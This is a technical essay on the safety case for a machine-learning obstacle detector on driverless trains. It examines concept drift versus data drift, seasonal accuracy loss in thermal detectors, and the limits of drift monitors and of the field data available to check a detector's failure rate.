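Another approach detects an object from the bump when a wheel runs over it, so the object's appearance doesn't matter. Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, put acceleration sensors on a freight wagon and let it roll over 60 objects at up to 15 km/h. A neural network distinguished these bumps from those of ordinary track and switches with an average accuracy of 99.6%; two simpler methods reached 85% and 89%. However, the sensors can detect an object only when a wheel is already on top of it. The method works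 without a list of obstacles, but testing it still requires one. Herrmann and colleagues found that the things trains run over, from animals and fallen trees to roof tiles and forgotten tools, were too varied to test one by one, so they chose stand-ins such as bones, birch sticks and steel wedges.

None of these methods can determine which unusual objects matter. A plastic bag on the rails isn't track, but the train shouldn't make an emergency stop for it. People have to make a rule about bags, and they can later change it.

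### When the definition changes

The clearest example of a changed definition comes from medicine. Until 2016, doctors commonly diagnosed sepsis when a patient with an infection had at least two of four signs: an abnormal temperature, a fast heartbeat, fast breathing and an abnormal white blood cell count. In February 2016, an international task force published a new definition, Sepsis-3, under which sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. The task force proposed measuring this with a score for how well the organs work.

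A patient with pneumonia has a temperature of 38.6 °C, a pulse of 104 and normally working organs. She has sepsis under the old definition but not under the new one. Her measurements are the same either way, so a computer model trained on the old diagnoses will go on predicting sepsis for patients like her, and it will be wrong from the day her hospital adopts the new definition. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls this a concept shift, in which the labelling changes but the distribution of the inputs doesn't.

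For years after others had switched, the US government's quality rules for hospitals still relied on the older signs, so the right answer for the same patient depended on whose rules were applied.

What train drivers must react to depends on the country. According to Rosić and colleagues, drivers in Great Britain who notice leaves on the track must take appropriate measures and report the leaves to traffic control, but drivers in many other countries don't have to. The rules on animals also differ significantly between European countries. There are no national requirements for obstacle detectors yet, so developers have to derive them from these rules for drivers. If a train is sold abroad, the correct output of its obstacle detector could therefore change even for identical images.

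Suppose a detector has learned to ignore large animals because its home country's rules allow it, and it misses 0.725% of all other obstacles. The train then moves to a country where it must brake for large animals. If it meets them as often as the Serbian drivers did, the detector's PFD rises to about 8.2%. This is far worse than the effect e-scooters are likely to have, because the detector ignores all large animals rather than missing only some of them.

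Countries define obstacles differently, so the definition is partly a convention, but we can't infer from these differences how often any one country changes it. Trains will always have to brake for people, but the rules for animals, branches and robots might change.

Laws can also change what trains must stop for. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, discusses new legal requirements together with concept drift and warns that existing safety measures may no longer be sufficient when requirements change. However, it uses the term very broadly, applying it also to a translation service that can't keep up with growing demand, where the correct translations haven't changed.

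A rule can also change the correct answer without mentioning obstacles. The danger zone beside a moving train grows with its speed, as Tagiew notes. If the operator raises the speed limit on a line from 100 to 140 km/h, a woman waiting beside the track at what used to be a safe distance may now be too close, although the camera records the same picture of her. If the detector only reports where people are and other software calculates the danger zone, the operator changes one number in that software and the detector is still right. But if the people who labelled the training images marked only people inside the old zone, the detector has learned a zone based on the old speed limit.

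It may be hard to find out which of these happened. Thomas and Conrad point out that developers often define such tasks only implicitly, through the training data, which can leave the definition ambiguous or incomplete. The operator's lists don't help with objects that the detector doesn't report. For example, an annotator might have left small branches unmarked in 2023 because trains ran over them anyway. That created an unwritten rule about branches, which nobody may remember when the operator changes the official rule years later.

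Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small, precisely described situations and writing down the required behaviour for each, with example images and their correct answers. This would take a lot of work, but it would give the operator a written definition to compare with the rulebook. Without one, the developers can't show that the definition of an obstacle has stayed the same, because they can't say what it originally was.

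## How detectors lose accuracy when their targets have not changed

If the operator never changes its rules and people in 2055 look just as they do today, Zeller and Schnitzer would be right about concept drift, but the detector could still get worse. Under the argument for excluding concept drift, every other change counts as data drift and is left to another part of the safety case. How much that part must cover depends on how much accuracy a detector can lose while its targets stay the same.

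### One camera at a Danish harbour

For *Seasons in Drift* (2021), Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues filmed a stretch of harbour front in Aalborg with a fixed thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. They kept two minutes from every half hour, for a total of 298 hours. The recordings run from May 2020 to May 2021, with a gap from October to December.

They trained six models on images from February, the coldest month. Four of these models learn what the harbour normally looks like and react to anything unusual. The other two, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, draw boxes around people, which is closer to what the train's detector does. They trained each detector on 100 labelled images and tested it on 100 new ones from each of three other months. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box is at least half of the area the two boxes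 cover together.

| Detector and training images | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5, February and March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

When trained only on February images, YOLOv5 scored 39% lower in April than in January, and Faster R-CNN scored 60% lower, even though the people they had to detect had not changed.

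One reason is that the contrast between people and their background can reverse in thermal images. In winter a person is usually warmer than the quay and appears brighter than it. When the sun has heated the quay, the same person can appear darker. The camera makes this worse because its shades of grey don't stand for fixed temperatures. *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge* (Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues, 2023) explains that cheaper thermal cameras show how warm something is relative to the coldest and warmest things in view. A hot engine in the picture could therefore change the shade of everybody near it.

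Nikolov and colleagues call all this concept drift, in the wide sense of the term. In the narrow sense it is nearly all data drift. Annotators marked the people they could see in each image, in August as well as in January, so the images still contained the right answer. (This also means that a person too faint for the annotators never counted as a miss, so the real loss may be larger.)

Weather explains only part of the loss. Temperature and humidity had the clearest link to performance among the conditions that Nikolov and colleagues checked, but their correlations with the two detectors' scores were only between 0.26 and 0.46, so each accounts for about 7% to 21% of the variation in those scores. The detectors did about equally badly in April and August, although April was on average only 5 °C warmer than February and August was 17 °C warmer. April was also very humid, at 97% on average.

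Adding 100 images from March helped, especially in April. But YOLOv5 also improved in January, when warm weather wasn't a problem, so part of the gain probably comes from having twice as many training images.

No sensible developer would train a railway detector on 100 images from the coldest month of the year, as the experiment did, so the size of the accuracy loss doesn't apply to the train. The experiment does show that a detector can get much worse without any change in the people it has to find.

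### More training data and newer detectors

In 2022, a competition tested whether other researchers could do better on a much larger set of labelled images from the same harbour. The competitors could train on the whole of February, and the organisers scored their detectors on eight other months. The measure was stricter about where exactly the boxes go, which makes all the scores lower. Johansen and colleagues report these results for the winning team and for the organisers' own baseline, a standard YOLOv5:

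| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.183 |
| Winner | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.478 |

The winning detector's accuracy fell 38% between January and July, and the baseline's fell 53%. July was cooler than June and August that year, so heat alone can't have caused these drops.

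The winner scored higher for September than for January, using only images from the competition. The baseline's poor September score was therefore due to a weakness of that detector, not an unavoidable effect of the season. No entrant scored higher for July than for January.

These scores matter for the train because the people in the images appear small. About 97% of them cover an area smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. On a train travelling at 100 km/h, an infrared camera would have to detect people who appear even smaller.

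Johansen and colleagues conclude that variety in the training images matters much more than their number. The team in second place trained on a single week because more images from February didn't improve its results. Nikolov and colleagues also recommend variety, but their results don't support this very well. They trained one YOLOv5 on 100 images from a single day and another on 100 images from the whole month. In April the first scored 0.539 and the second 0.486, so including a few more cold days evidently didn't help the detector in spring.

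Detectors have improved since then, but their accuracy still varies with the season. In *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, Zaben and Islam (2026) adapted a newer YOLO model to LTDv2, the enlarged harbour dataset released by Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues (2025). The model scored 0.610 in February and 0.438 in April, a loss of 28%. Another competition on the same data attracted 14 teams to its final phase, and *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) again describes failures that depend on the month.

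### Weather and darkness

The most recent measurements for ordinary cameras come from roads. Mahin, Das and colleagues (*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, 2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Darkness was by far the worst, cutting the overall score by 50% to 63%, while fog hardly affected it.

But the overall score is an average over cars, buses, trucks and people, and people did suffer in fog. These are the shares of people that one of the better detectors, YOLO11m, missed:

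| Conditions | People missed |
|---|---|
| Clear day | 45% |
| Snow | 53% |
| Fog | 55% |
| Rain | 58% |
| Night | 64% |

The detector's average score rose slightly in fog, partly because it did better on buses, but the foggy images contained only 23 buses. A safety assessor who looked only at the average would conclude that fog is harmless.

None of these numbers is close to the train's limit of 1%. They cover many small and distant people in single images, while a train can use several images and several sensors.

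Mahin and colleagues' design does not isolate the effect of the weather, although they claim it does. The clear images come from one dataset and all the others from a second one, so the streets differ too, and probably the cameras. To separate these effects, they would have had to test the detectors on clear images from the second dataset.

The detector may also not be the cause of such losses. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual scores don't show whether a model has failed to adapt or the data have become harder. Training a second detector on night images could settle which it is. If the second detector does much better at night, the first one lacked the right training. If it does just as badly, the images contain too little information, and more training won't help. The danger to someone on the track is the same either way, but the operator needs to know the cause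 to decide whether to retrain the detector or run the train more slowly at night.

There seem to be no comparable measurements for railways. The OSDaR23 dataset can't provide them because Tagiew and colleagues recorded all of it in Hamburg in September 2021. *SynRailObs* (2025), which presents synthetic images for training railway detectors, states that such detectors get significantly worse, particularly at detecting obstacles, when conditions differ from those in training. That claim seems likely, but comparing conditions isn't the same as following one detector on one line through the seasons.

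### Dirt, scratches and dust inside the camera

The camera also changes, even if nobody touches it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists mud and insects on the protective window, which block part of the view but can be washed off. Fine dust that settles on the image sensor itself is harder to remove and leaves dark spots in the same place in every image. Water in the housing can short-circuit the sensor completely, but that failure is easy to notice.

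A dark spot can matter more on a train than on a car because, on a straight line, distant people on the track all appear in nearly the same small part of the image. With the infrared camera from the earlier example, a person at the braking distance for 100 km/h is 9 pixels tall. A spot 10 pixels across in the wrong place could hide that person until the train is about 330 m away. If the train started braking there, it would still be travelling at about 38 km/h when it reached the person, whereas with a clean sensor it could have stopped in time. In practice, curves and vibration would probably move the person out from behind the spot, and the other sensors might detect them.

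Researchers can measure how dirt affects a detector by adding artificial dirt to images. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) does this with images from a well-known driving dataset, adding simulated dirt at three levels of severity, as well as water blur, scratches and other soiling. Because the scene is otherwise unchanged, any additional misses must be due to the dirt. Real dirt is harder to study. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) examined Woodscape, a dataset for teaching software to recognise dirty lenses, and found imprecise labels and data leakage. Information from the test images had slipped into the training images, which made the results look too good.

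All of this concerns cars. Nobody seems to have published how many more people a railway detector misses after its camera has spent ten years at the front of a train. Schnitzer and colleagues require their track detector to cope with dust on the lens, so tests before release can cover moderate dirt. Those tests will not cover scratches that build up over fifteen years unless somebody simulates them.

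### New cameras and new software

Replacing a discontinued camera can change what a grey value means, as in the earlier thermal example. More often, the new camera will be only slightly sharper or noisier than the old one, which is data drift. The problem is worse when a workshop replaces a thermal camera that measures actual temperatures with a cheaper one that shows only relative warmth. The new pictures may look fine to the mechanic, but a person's shade now depends on what else is in view.

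Recalibration can shift the images without any new hardware. The RWS workshop's *Challenge* (2025), from the organisers of the latest harbour competition, lists it with temperature and weather as a cause of gradual decline in a detector's performance. Zaben and Islam mention it too, but their harbour scores mix all these causes, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss is due to recalibration.

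*Impact Analysis of Data Drift Towards The Development of Safety-Critical Automotive System* (2024) describes a setup for traffic signs in which a driving simulator changes light, weather, season and camera separately. This is the right design for isolating the effect of each change, though a simulator reproduces only the effects programmed into it.

Software can also change the images before they reach the detector. Before a camera's raw readings become a picture, other programs typically adjust the brightness, remove noise and compress the result, and an update to any of them could suddenly alter every image. *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images* (2022) proposes modelling this processing explicitly and connecting the model to both the raw data and the learning system. On a railway, developers who have kept their raw recordings could run them through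 the updated software and check whether the detector still finds the same people.

A new camera is harder to test this way, because the old recordings contain only what the old camera captured. The operator would have to mount both cameras on a train for a while and compare the results. No published figure seems to exist for how much accuracy a railway detector loses after either kind of change.

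### What grows or gets built beside the line

Someone in a dark coat is easier to see in front of a pale wall than in front of a hedge. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) states that an object's visibility to a camera also depends on its contrast and colour relative to the background. People can therefore become harder to detect if the railway lets bushes grow behind a crossing or puts up a dark noise barrier.

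Tagiew and colleagues cite German experiments that measured this effect in human drivers, using objects of 0.4 m². By day, drivers detected an object at a median distance of more than 750 m when its contrast with the background was 30%, but at only 240 m when the contrast was 8%. A detector won't lose exactly the same distance, but its camera receives the same low contrast.

Wildlife cameras are the closest comparison for detectors. For *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected images from 546 cameras at fixed sites, covering at least six months per camera as plants grew and the seasons changed. They identified the animals with BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological data. Without adaptation to the site, the model was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras but 50–80% accurate at another 162.

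The first group is good evidence that a frozen model can stay accurate when the background changes. The second is weaker evidence of drift than it looks, because the model did badly at many sites from the start and the mix of species also changed.

The study also leaves out the mistakes that matter most for a train. Jeon and colleagues kept only images in which another detector had found an animal with high confidence, so if new leaves hid an animal from that detector, the image isn't in the dataset. A high accuracy therefore shows that the model could name easily found animals, but the train's safety case depends on detecting people who are hard to find.

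### What training on varied images can do

Developers can try to prevent this loss of accuracy by training the detector on every season and kind of weather from the start, using synthetic recordings where real ones are scarce, but this can make small targets harder to detect. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) reports one winter test of drone detection in which adding synthetic seasons and weather to the training images raised the score for medium-sized drones from 0.463 to 0.794. The scores for small and very small drones fell, and since most of the drones were small, the detector did worse overall. A similar drop would be a problem on a train, where a detector is most needed for people who are small in the image.

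Siemens Mobility relies partly on foundation models, whose training covers far more variety than any railway dataset. *Drift Happens* (2026), which compares how different kinds of neural network lose accuracy over time in three fields, offers some support for this approach. The features that made a network most accurate on data from its own period were the first to become less useful later. Large frozen models trained on broad data started out less accurate but declined more steadily. A steady decline is easier to plan for, but a train's detector can't be much less accurate at the start.

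Regularly retraining a model on new images from the same place can make it less accurate. For 20 of their wildlife cameras, Jeon and colleagues compared the original model with one retrained on everything the camera had recorded so far. In the following period, the original model's accuracy averaged 75.8% and the retrained model's 53.2%, and the retrained model was worse at all 20 sites. This was mainly because a camera may record hundreds of images of one animal and hardly any of another, and because both the mix of species and the background can change a lot from one period to the next. A training method that allows for the uneven numbers raised accuracy to 82.2%. Images from a train are even more uneven, since nearly all of them show empty track.

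All of this evidence covers periods much shorter than a train's service life. The harbour recordings span a year, and wildlife cameras needed only six months of data to be included. There is not yet good reason to believe either that a frozen detector stays accurate for decades or that a well-trained one can't.

### What the exclusion protects without a monitor

Without concept drift, old labels stay correct. Nikolov and colleagues could add images from March to those from February because a person in the February images still counted as a person. The developers of a train could likewise keep using their old recordings to retrain the detector or to test new camera software. Being able to reuse old data is worth a lot of money, but it does not keep the detector accurate.

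The operator can deal with some data drift without continuous monitoring. A year of recordings before release would cover the seasons, but the test results should be broken down by month. If obstacles are equally common all year and the detector's PFD is 0.725% for eleven months, a PFD above about 4% in the remaining month is enough to push the yearly figure over 1%. The test images should also be more recent than the training images. According to *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing changes in datasets, mixing old and recent data at random can make a model look more robust than it is.

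New cameras and software updates arrive on known dates, so the maintenance rules can require a test after each change. That works as long as somebody tells the people responsible for the detector about the change.

Slow changes are harder to notice. Suppose that wear, dirt and growing vegetation together increase the number of misses by 2% a year. After the first year the PFD rises from 0.725% to 0.74%, which nobody would notice. After a little more than sixteen years, about halfway through the train's life, it passes 1%. *dashi* warns of this kind of decline, which can go unnoticed until somebody revises the model.

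The data drift monitor was supposed to catch such changes, but the safe.trAIn project ended without one. Until one exists, excluding concept drift does not protect passengers and people on the track from a detector that becomes slightly less accurate every year.

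## Whether a failed assumption would be noticed in time

Even if the missing monitor for data drift were built and worked perfectly, it would not detect the change that Zeller and Schnitzer rule out, in which the images stay the same but the right answers to them change.

### Two railways with the same images

A monitor that receives only camera images cannot detect a rule change that leaves those images the same. For example, suppose two railways use the same frozen detector and their cameras deliver identical images, including a fallen branch about once a week. Trains on the first railway may run over branches, but the operator of the second has changed the rule so that trains must stop for them. The monitor has to produce the same result on both railways, so it either misses the change on the second or raises a false alarm on the first.

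It doesn't help to give the monitor the detector's output as well. The detector computes its answer, its confidence and all its internal features from the image by a fixed formula, so they are also the same on both railways. If P(X) doesn't change, then for any monitor of this kind

P(alarm | the right answers have changed) = P(alarm | nothing has changed)

An engineer who sets the monitor to give a false alarm in 5% of weeks will therefore still get an alarm in only 5% of weeks after the rule changes. More images or a larger network won't make the monitor better at detecting the change. *One or two things we know about concept drift* likewise states that only virtual drift, a change in the inputs, has to be considered when there are no labels.

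Real changes are rarely this pure. In the earlier examples, the marker posts made smudges more common, and the new thermal camera changed the shade of everything. A monitor that compares images would detect both changes, but it couldn't show whether the right answers had changed too.

Some methods estimate a model's performance without new labels, but they assume there is no concept drift, which is what the operator wants to check. Suppose that in the developers' tests the detector missed 0.5% of obstacles by day and 1.5% at dusk, and a fifth of all obstacles turned up at dusk. Its PFD was 0.7%. If a new timetable raises the share at dusk to 60%, an engineer can calculate a new PFD of 1.1% from the old test results. This is a useful warning about data drift, but it relies on the old labels, so it is correct only if there has been no concept drift.

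### Comparing batches of images

SafeML measures how far the data in operation have moved from the training data. After training, the engineers draw a curve for each measurement and each class of object, showing what share of the training examples lies below each value. In operation, they collect a batch of new images, draw the same curves and measure the gap between the two sets. They trust the model's answers if the gap is small, and a person should take over if it is large.

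Several statistics measure the gap between training data and operating data. Suppose five training patches have brightness values of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170, and a dirty lens makes every patch 10 shades darker. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distribution curves, is 0.4. The Wasserstein distance, the area between the curves, is 10 shades.

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist applied five such measures to nuImages, a dataset of 93,000 annotated street scenes. They cut out the annotated objects, trained a network to sort them into 23 classes and compared the training and test images for each class. The network's average accuracy was about 91%. Accuracy was lowest for barriers, at 76%, and the distance between training and test images was also notably large for that class. They conclude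 that distance and accuracy are correlated, and that a vehicle could use this correlation to detect concept drift early by constantly checking itself.

Bergler and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that, because they made the test set by splitting existing data at random, so nothing had changed between training and testing. The correlation is between classes, and a simpler explanation is that barriers come in many shapes, which makes them hard to classify and also makes any two samples of them differ. One sentence in the paper's discussion describes the opposite relation, with larger distances for classes the network classified better. Bergler and colleagues acknowledge that the method is too slow for real-time use and that somebody still has to find suitable thresholds.

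They also use "concept drift" in the wide sense. Their example is a car trained in city traffic that has to recognise animals and fallen trees in the countryside. Under the narrow definition of concept drift, this is data drift, which SafeML might well detect, but it can't detect a change in the kinds of fallen tree the car has to stop for.

Thresholds are hard to set because a statistical test becomes more sensitive as the number of images grows. With two batches of n independent images each, the usual 5% threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 1.36 · √(2/n), which is 0.19 for 100 images and 0.006 for 100,000. A fleet of trains collects millions of images, so almost any difference, such as a slightly cloudier month, will be statistically significant. Consecutive video images are also nearly identical, so the number of independent images is much smaller than the number of files,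 by an amount nobody knows exactly. The operator instead needs to know the distance at which the detector starts to miss more people, and finding it requires labels.

Evidence is mixed on whether changes in a model's inputs predict a loss of accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore et al., 2024) tested three drift detection methods on X-ray images, including some from the start of the coronavirus pandemic. It found that a model's performance is a poor guide to whether its inputs have drifted, and that the methods' success depended heavily on the number of images. In the Danish harbour recordings, the weather also only weakly predicted the detectors' scores. An alarm from an input monitor is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure recall.

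### Looking for unfamiliar objects

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags individual images or objects that don't resemble a model's training data, on the assumption that the model is less reliable on them. In a 2025 keynote on the safe.trAIn project, which worked on OOD detection, Zeller presented a method called PROWL. Engineers first use a foundation model to compute typical features for every kind of object in the ODD, then store them. In operation, PROWL compares each part of the image with the stored features and marks any part that matches none of them.

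In the examples shown, PROWL marked a shopping trolley and a signal box, neither of which was in the ODD for that experiment. It can also mark a familiar object whose typical features are hidden, such as a person in an odd pose. PROWL is probably the most useful of these methods for a train, because it could react to the first delivery robot on the line, so the operator wouldn't have to wait for a batch of them.

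A train must not stop for every unfamiliar thing beside the track, such as a signal box. Meller and colleagues say the main challenge is distinguishing relevant unknown objects from background, because some objects appear far more often than others.

OOD detection won't help with the new rule about branches. Fallen branches were in the training data, so they are familiar under either rule. The method treats familiar inputs as safe, so it gets them wrong when the rule for them changes.

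Engineers find such monitors hard to specify even when the rules don't change. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, interviewed ten people who work on machine learning for critical systems, mostly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five of them struggled to define what a monitor should measure and where to set the limits. Several didn't know how a model's confidence relates to whether it is right. Computing power was also a problem because a monitor has to share a small on-board computer with everything else. Four interviewees could observe only the model's inputs and outputs, in one case because the supplier refused to reveal more. A railway that buys its detector from a manufacturer could easily be in the same position, and then couldn't run any monitor that needs the model's internal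 features.

### How many encounters it takes to measure the PFD

When the correct answers are known, developers can in principle estimate the detector's probability of failure on demand (PFD) by counting how often it misses an obstacle. According to the keynote, the project's developers planned to do this offline, before the train enters service, on validation data with known answers. Doing the same in service takes a long time because real demands are rare.

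Suppose the operator wants to use real encounters to show with 95% confidence that the detector's probability of failure on demand is at most 1%. If it were exactly 1%, the detector would find n obstacles in a row with probability 0.99ⁿ. This drops below 5% at n = 299, so the operator needs 299 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one obstacle, the operator needs 473 encounters in total.

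A good detector can easily fail this test. With the PFD of 0.725% from the earlier example, it has only an 11% chance of finding 299 obstacles in a row. To be likely to pass, a detector would have to be much better than the target requires.

Noticing that a detector has become worse is a different task. To distinguish a PFD of 2% from one of 1%, let n be the number of demands, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of overlooking the change. The usual normal approximation gives

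n = [(1.645 · √(0.01 · 0.99) + 0.842 · √(0.02 · 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

The operator would expect about 8 misses among these 790 demands if the miss rate were 1% and about 16 if it were 2%, and would raise the alarm at about 13.

How long this takes depends on how often dangerous encounters happen. Meller and colleagues give the frequency only as "< 1 Jahr" (less than one a year), without specifying whether this is per train, per line or for a whole fleet. Per train is the natural reading, and the survey of Serbian drivers suggests that it is about right. It found one dangerous event per driver every two years. A train that runs sixteen hours a day needs perhaps four drivers, so it would have about two such events a year. That is somewhat more than the project's figure, but the survey also counted near misses, and the lines were different.

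The table shows how long a fleet of 100 trains would need under both assumptions. The last row uses the earlier example of the new rule about branches.

| What the operator wants to show | Demands needed | One demand per train a year | Two per train a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFD is at most 1% (no misses) | 299 | 3 years | 18 months |
| PFD is at most 1% (one miss) | 473 | 4.7 years | 2.4 years |
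| PFD has risen from 1% to 2% | about 790 | 8 years | 4 years |
| PFD has risen from 1% to 5.7% | about 75 | 9 months | 4–5 months |

If the true frequency is below one per train a year, as Meller and colleagues report, all the times in the third column are minimums. A fleet of 20 trains would need five times as long. For a doubled PFD, that is longer than the trains will last.

Large failures are therefore noticed fairly quickly and small ones hardly at all, but even nine months is a long time for trains to keep hitting obstacles they should stop for. The evidence also consists of the events the detector is supposed to prevent. In the eight years it takes to notice that the PFD has doubled, the detector misses about eight more dangerous obstacles, possibly including people, than it would have at 1%.

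### Checking after every encounter

The calculation for 790 demands assumes that the operator checks the result only once, at the end of eight years. An operator would check sooner, but repeating an ordinary 5% test every month raises the chance of at least one false alarm far above 5% over the years.

Sequential tests solve this problem, and they can be explained as a bet. The operator stakes one euro on the claim that the PFD is above 1%. Every time the detector finds an obstacle, the operator multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%, and every time it misses one, the operator doubles the stake. If the PFD is 1% or less, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 euros is at most one in twenty, however often the operator checks. The operator can therefore update the stake after every encounter and raise the alarm at 20 euros.

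Five misses among the first 51 demands would be enough for an alarm. On average, the alarm comes after a little over 100 demands if the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 5.7%, but takes at least 765 if it is 2%. Being able to check at any time therefore does little to speed up the detection of small changes. A long period of good performance also shrinks the stake, so it takes longer to recover when something goes wrong. The operator could restart the bet every year, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

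*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) develops this approach for models in service. Its test raises an alarm only if the model's error rate has risen by more than the operator will tolerate, so it ignores harmless changes, which the monitors based on image statistics can't do. It also works for concept drift, because it counts errors whatever their cause. However, it requires the correct answers to compare with the model's predictions.

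*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou et al., 2024) replaces the true errors, which require labels, with the predictions of a second model trained to estimate when the first is wrong. This may work for dark or blurred images, where the detector has often been wrong before. But the second model was also trained on old labels. Ignoring a branch was correct under the old rule, so the second model will predict that the detector is still correct when it ignores one.

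### Where the right answers could come from

An operator who doesn't want to wait for dangerous encounters can get answers from at least five other sources, but only some of them can reveal a changed concept.

| Source | Could it reveal a changed concept? | Could it reveal data drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling recorded journeys | Yes, if annotators apply the current rules | Yes |
| Staged test objects | Only if someone stages the object affected | Yes, mainly from cameras and software |
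| A second detector | Only if it doesn't share the old definition | Yes, unless both detectors fail together |
| Near-miss reports | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Human drivers | Yes | Yes, where the driver sees more than the detector |

Relabelling is the most thorough of these, but searching all the footage would be impractical. A train that runs sixteen hours a day produces 5,840 hours of video a year, with about one dangerous encounter in it. Finding 299 encounters would mean watching about 1.7 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work. Annotators need a way to narrow the search that doesn't rely on the detector's own alarms, which lead only to the obstacles it found.

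Recordings make distant objects easier to label because they also show those objects as the train gets closer. A smudge that nobody can identify at 500 metres may be an obvious signpost at 100. An annotator can then trace it back through the recording and label the distant image correctly, unless the object moves away before it can be identified. In the example of the marker posts, the probability that a smudge was a person fell from 17% to 5%. An operator could detect that change by following up about 45 smudges, far fewer than the 790 dangerous encounters, because every smudge counts as evidence and most are harmless. Software could do much of this work by using the detector's output at close range to label the earlier images.

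But annotators can reveal a new rule only if they know about it. If the company gives them the labelling guidelines from 2025, they will still mark branches as "no obstacle" in 2040, and the detector will look perfect, because relabelling under old guidelines measures only data drift.

Staged tests, like the project's runs towards dummies in Berlin-Spandau, are much faster. If one approach takes twenty minutes, 299 take about 100 hours. The operator could repeat them every year with the cameras and software then in use, which would be a good way to notice a scratched lens.

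Making 299 approaches isn't the same as testing 299 independent obstacles. Suppose the testers approach ten different dummies 30 times each, and the results for the same dummy are correlated at 0.5. By the standard formula for grouped samples, these 300 approaches carry about as much information as 300 / (1 + 29 · 0.5), or roughly 19 independent ones. Using more dummies and fewer approaches to each would be better. Staged tests also include only what the testers think of. Testers who know that branches now matter could put one on the track to measure how bad the problem is, but they would already know that the rule has changed.

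A second detector, such as one that uses the lidar, makes it possible to estimate the recall of the camera's detector. Suppose the second detector finds 80 people, and the camera's detector finds 72 of them. If the two fail independently, the camera's recall is about 72/80, or 90%. The comparison can include harmless encounters, such as with workers beside the track, so data accumulates much faster than it would from dangerous encounters alone.

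The comparison gives a reliable estimate of the camera's recall only if the two detectors miss people independently. Suppose the camera found 90 of 100 people, but ten more were lying flat between the rails, where both detectors always miss them. The camera has then found 90 of 110, so its true recall is 82%, but the comparison still gives 90%. Gleirscher and colleagues also rely on independent channels to reduce the probability of a miss. Peleska and colleagues describe a design with three units of two channels each, in which the train goes to a safe state unless all three units agree. An operator could save the recordings of such disagreements and have people label them, which would leave far fewer recordings to check.

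Comparing two detectors trained on the same labels won't reveal the new rule about branches, because they will agree. But if the project's lidar detector, which doesn't use machine learning, reports a large branch and the trained detector doesn't, someone who knows the current rule can work out which is right. A crude second detector that has never learned what counts as an obstacle is therefore more useful for this check than a sophisticated one that has.

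Near-miss reports don't depend on any detector or on what its developers anticipated. A track worker who sees a train run into a branch without braking can report it, even if nobody had expected branches to be a problem. But many misses have no witness, and a trespasser who jumps aside is unlikely to report it. If people report only half of the misses, a PFD of 2% looks like 1%. Driverless trains also have no driver to file reports, and drivers used to file most of them.

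Wheel sensors could fill part of that gap. The ones Herrmann and colleagues tested react too late for braking, but a bump without an earlier alarm strongly suggests that the detector missed something, and the operator could then check the recording. This works only for objects the wheels run over.

Human drivers are the most natural comparison, because the project based its safety argument on them. Tagiew and Balaji explain that the EU's common safety method for railways accepts three ways to judge a risk: following a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The second allows a human driver as the reference, and the project's target, as stated in the keynote, was to be "overall as good as driver".

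Drivers could also help reveal a changed concept, because the railway tells them when the rules change. Suppose the detector runs on a train that still has a driver, with its output recorded but not connected to the brakes. After the new rule takes effect, the driver brakes for a branch and the detector reports nothing. One such case is enough to start an investigation, without any statistics. Of the five sources, only this one involves someone applying the current rules as part of their normal work.

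Agreement between the driver and the detector proves much less, because an obstacle that both miss doesn't appear in the comparison. The published figures for drivers are also hard to reconcile because they measure different things. The project assumes that drivers make errors in 1% of cases, while the accident data that Tagiew and Balaji cite suggest that drivers avoid only 12% of collisions. A driver may see someone in time and still be unable to stop. An operator that takes human performance as the standard should first decide which of the two measures it means.

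The comparison is also easiest to make before the railway goes driverless. A few years with drivers on board would be a good time to find mistakes in the original definition of an obstacle. But the rules could change ten or twenty years later, when the only drivers left to notice may be those on other trains that use the same line.

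## How to state the exclusion so that it can be withdrawn

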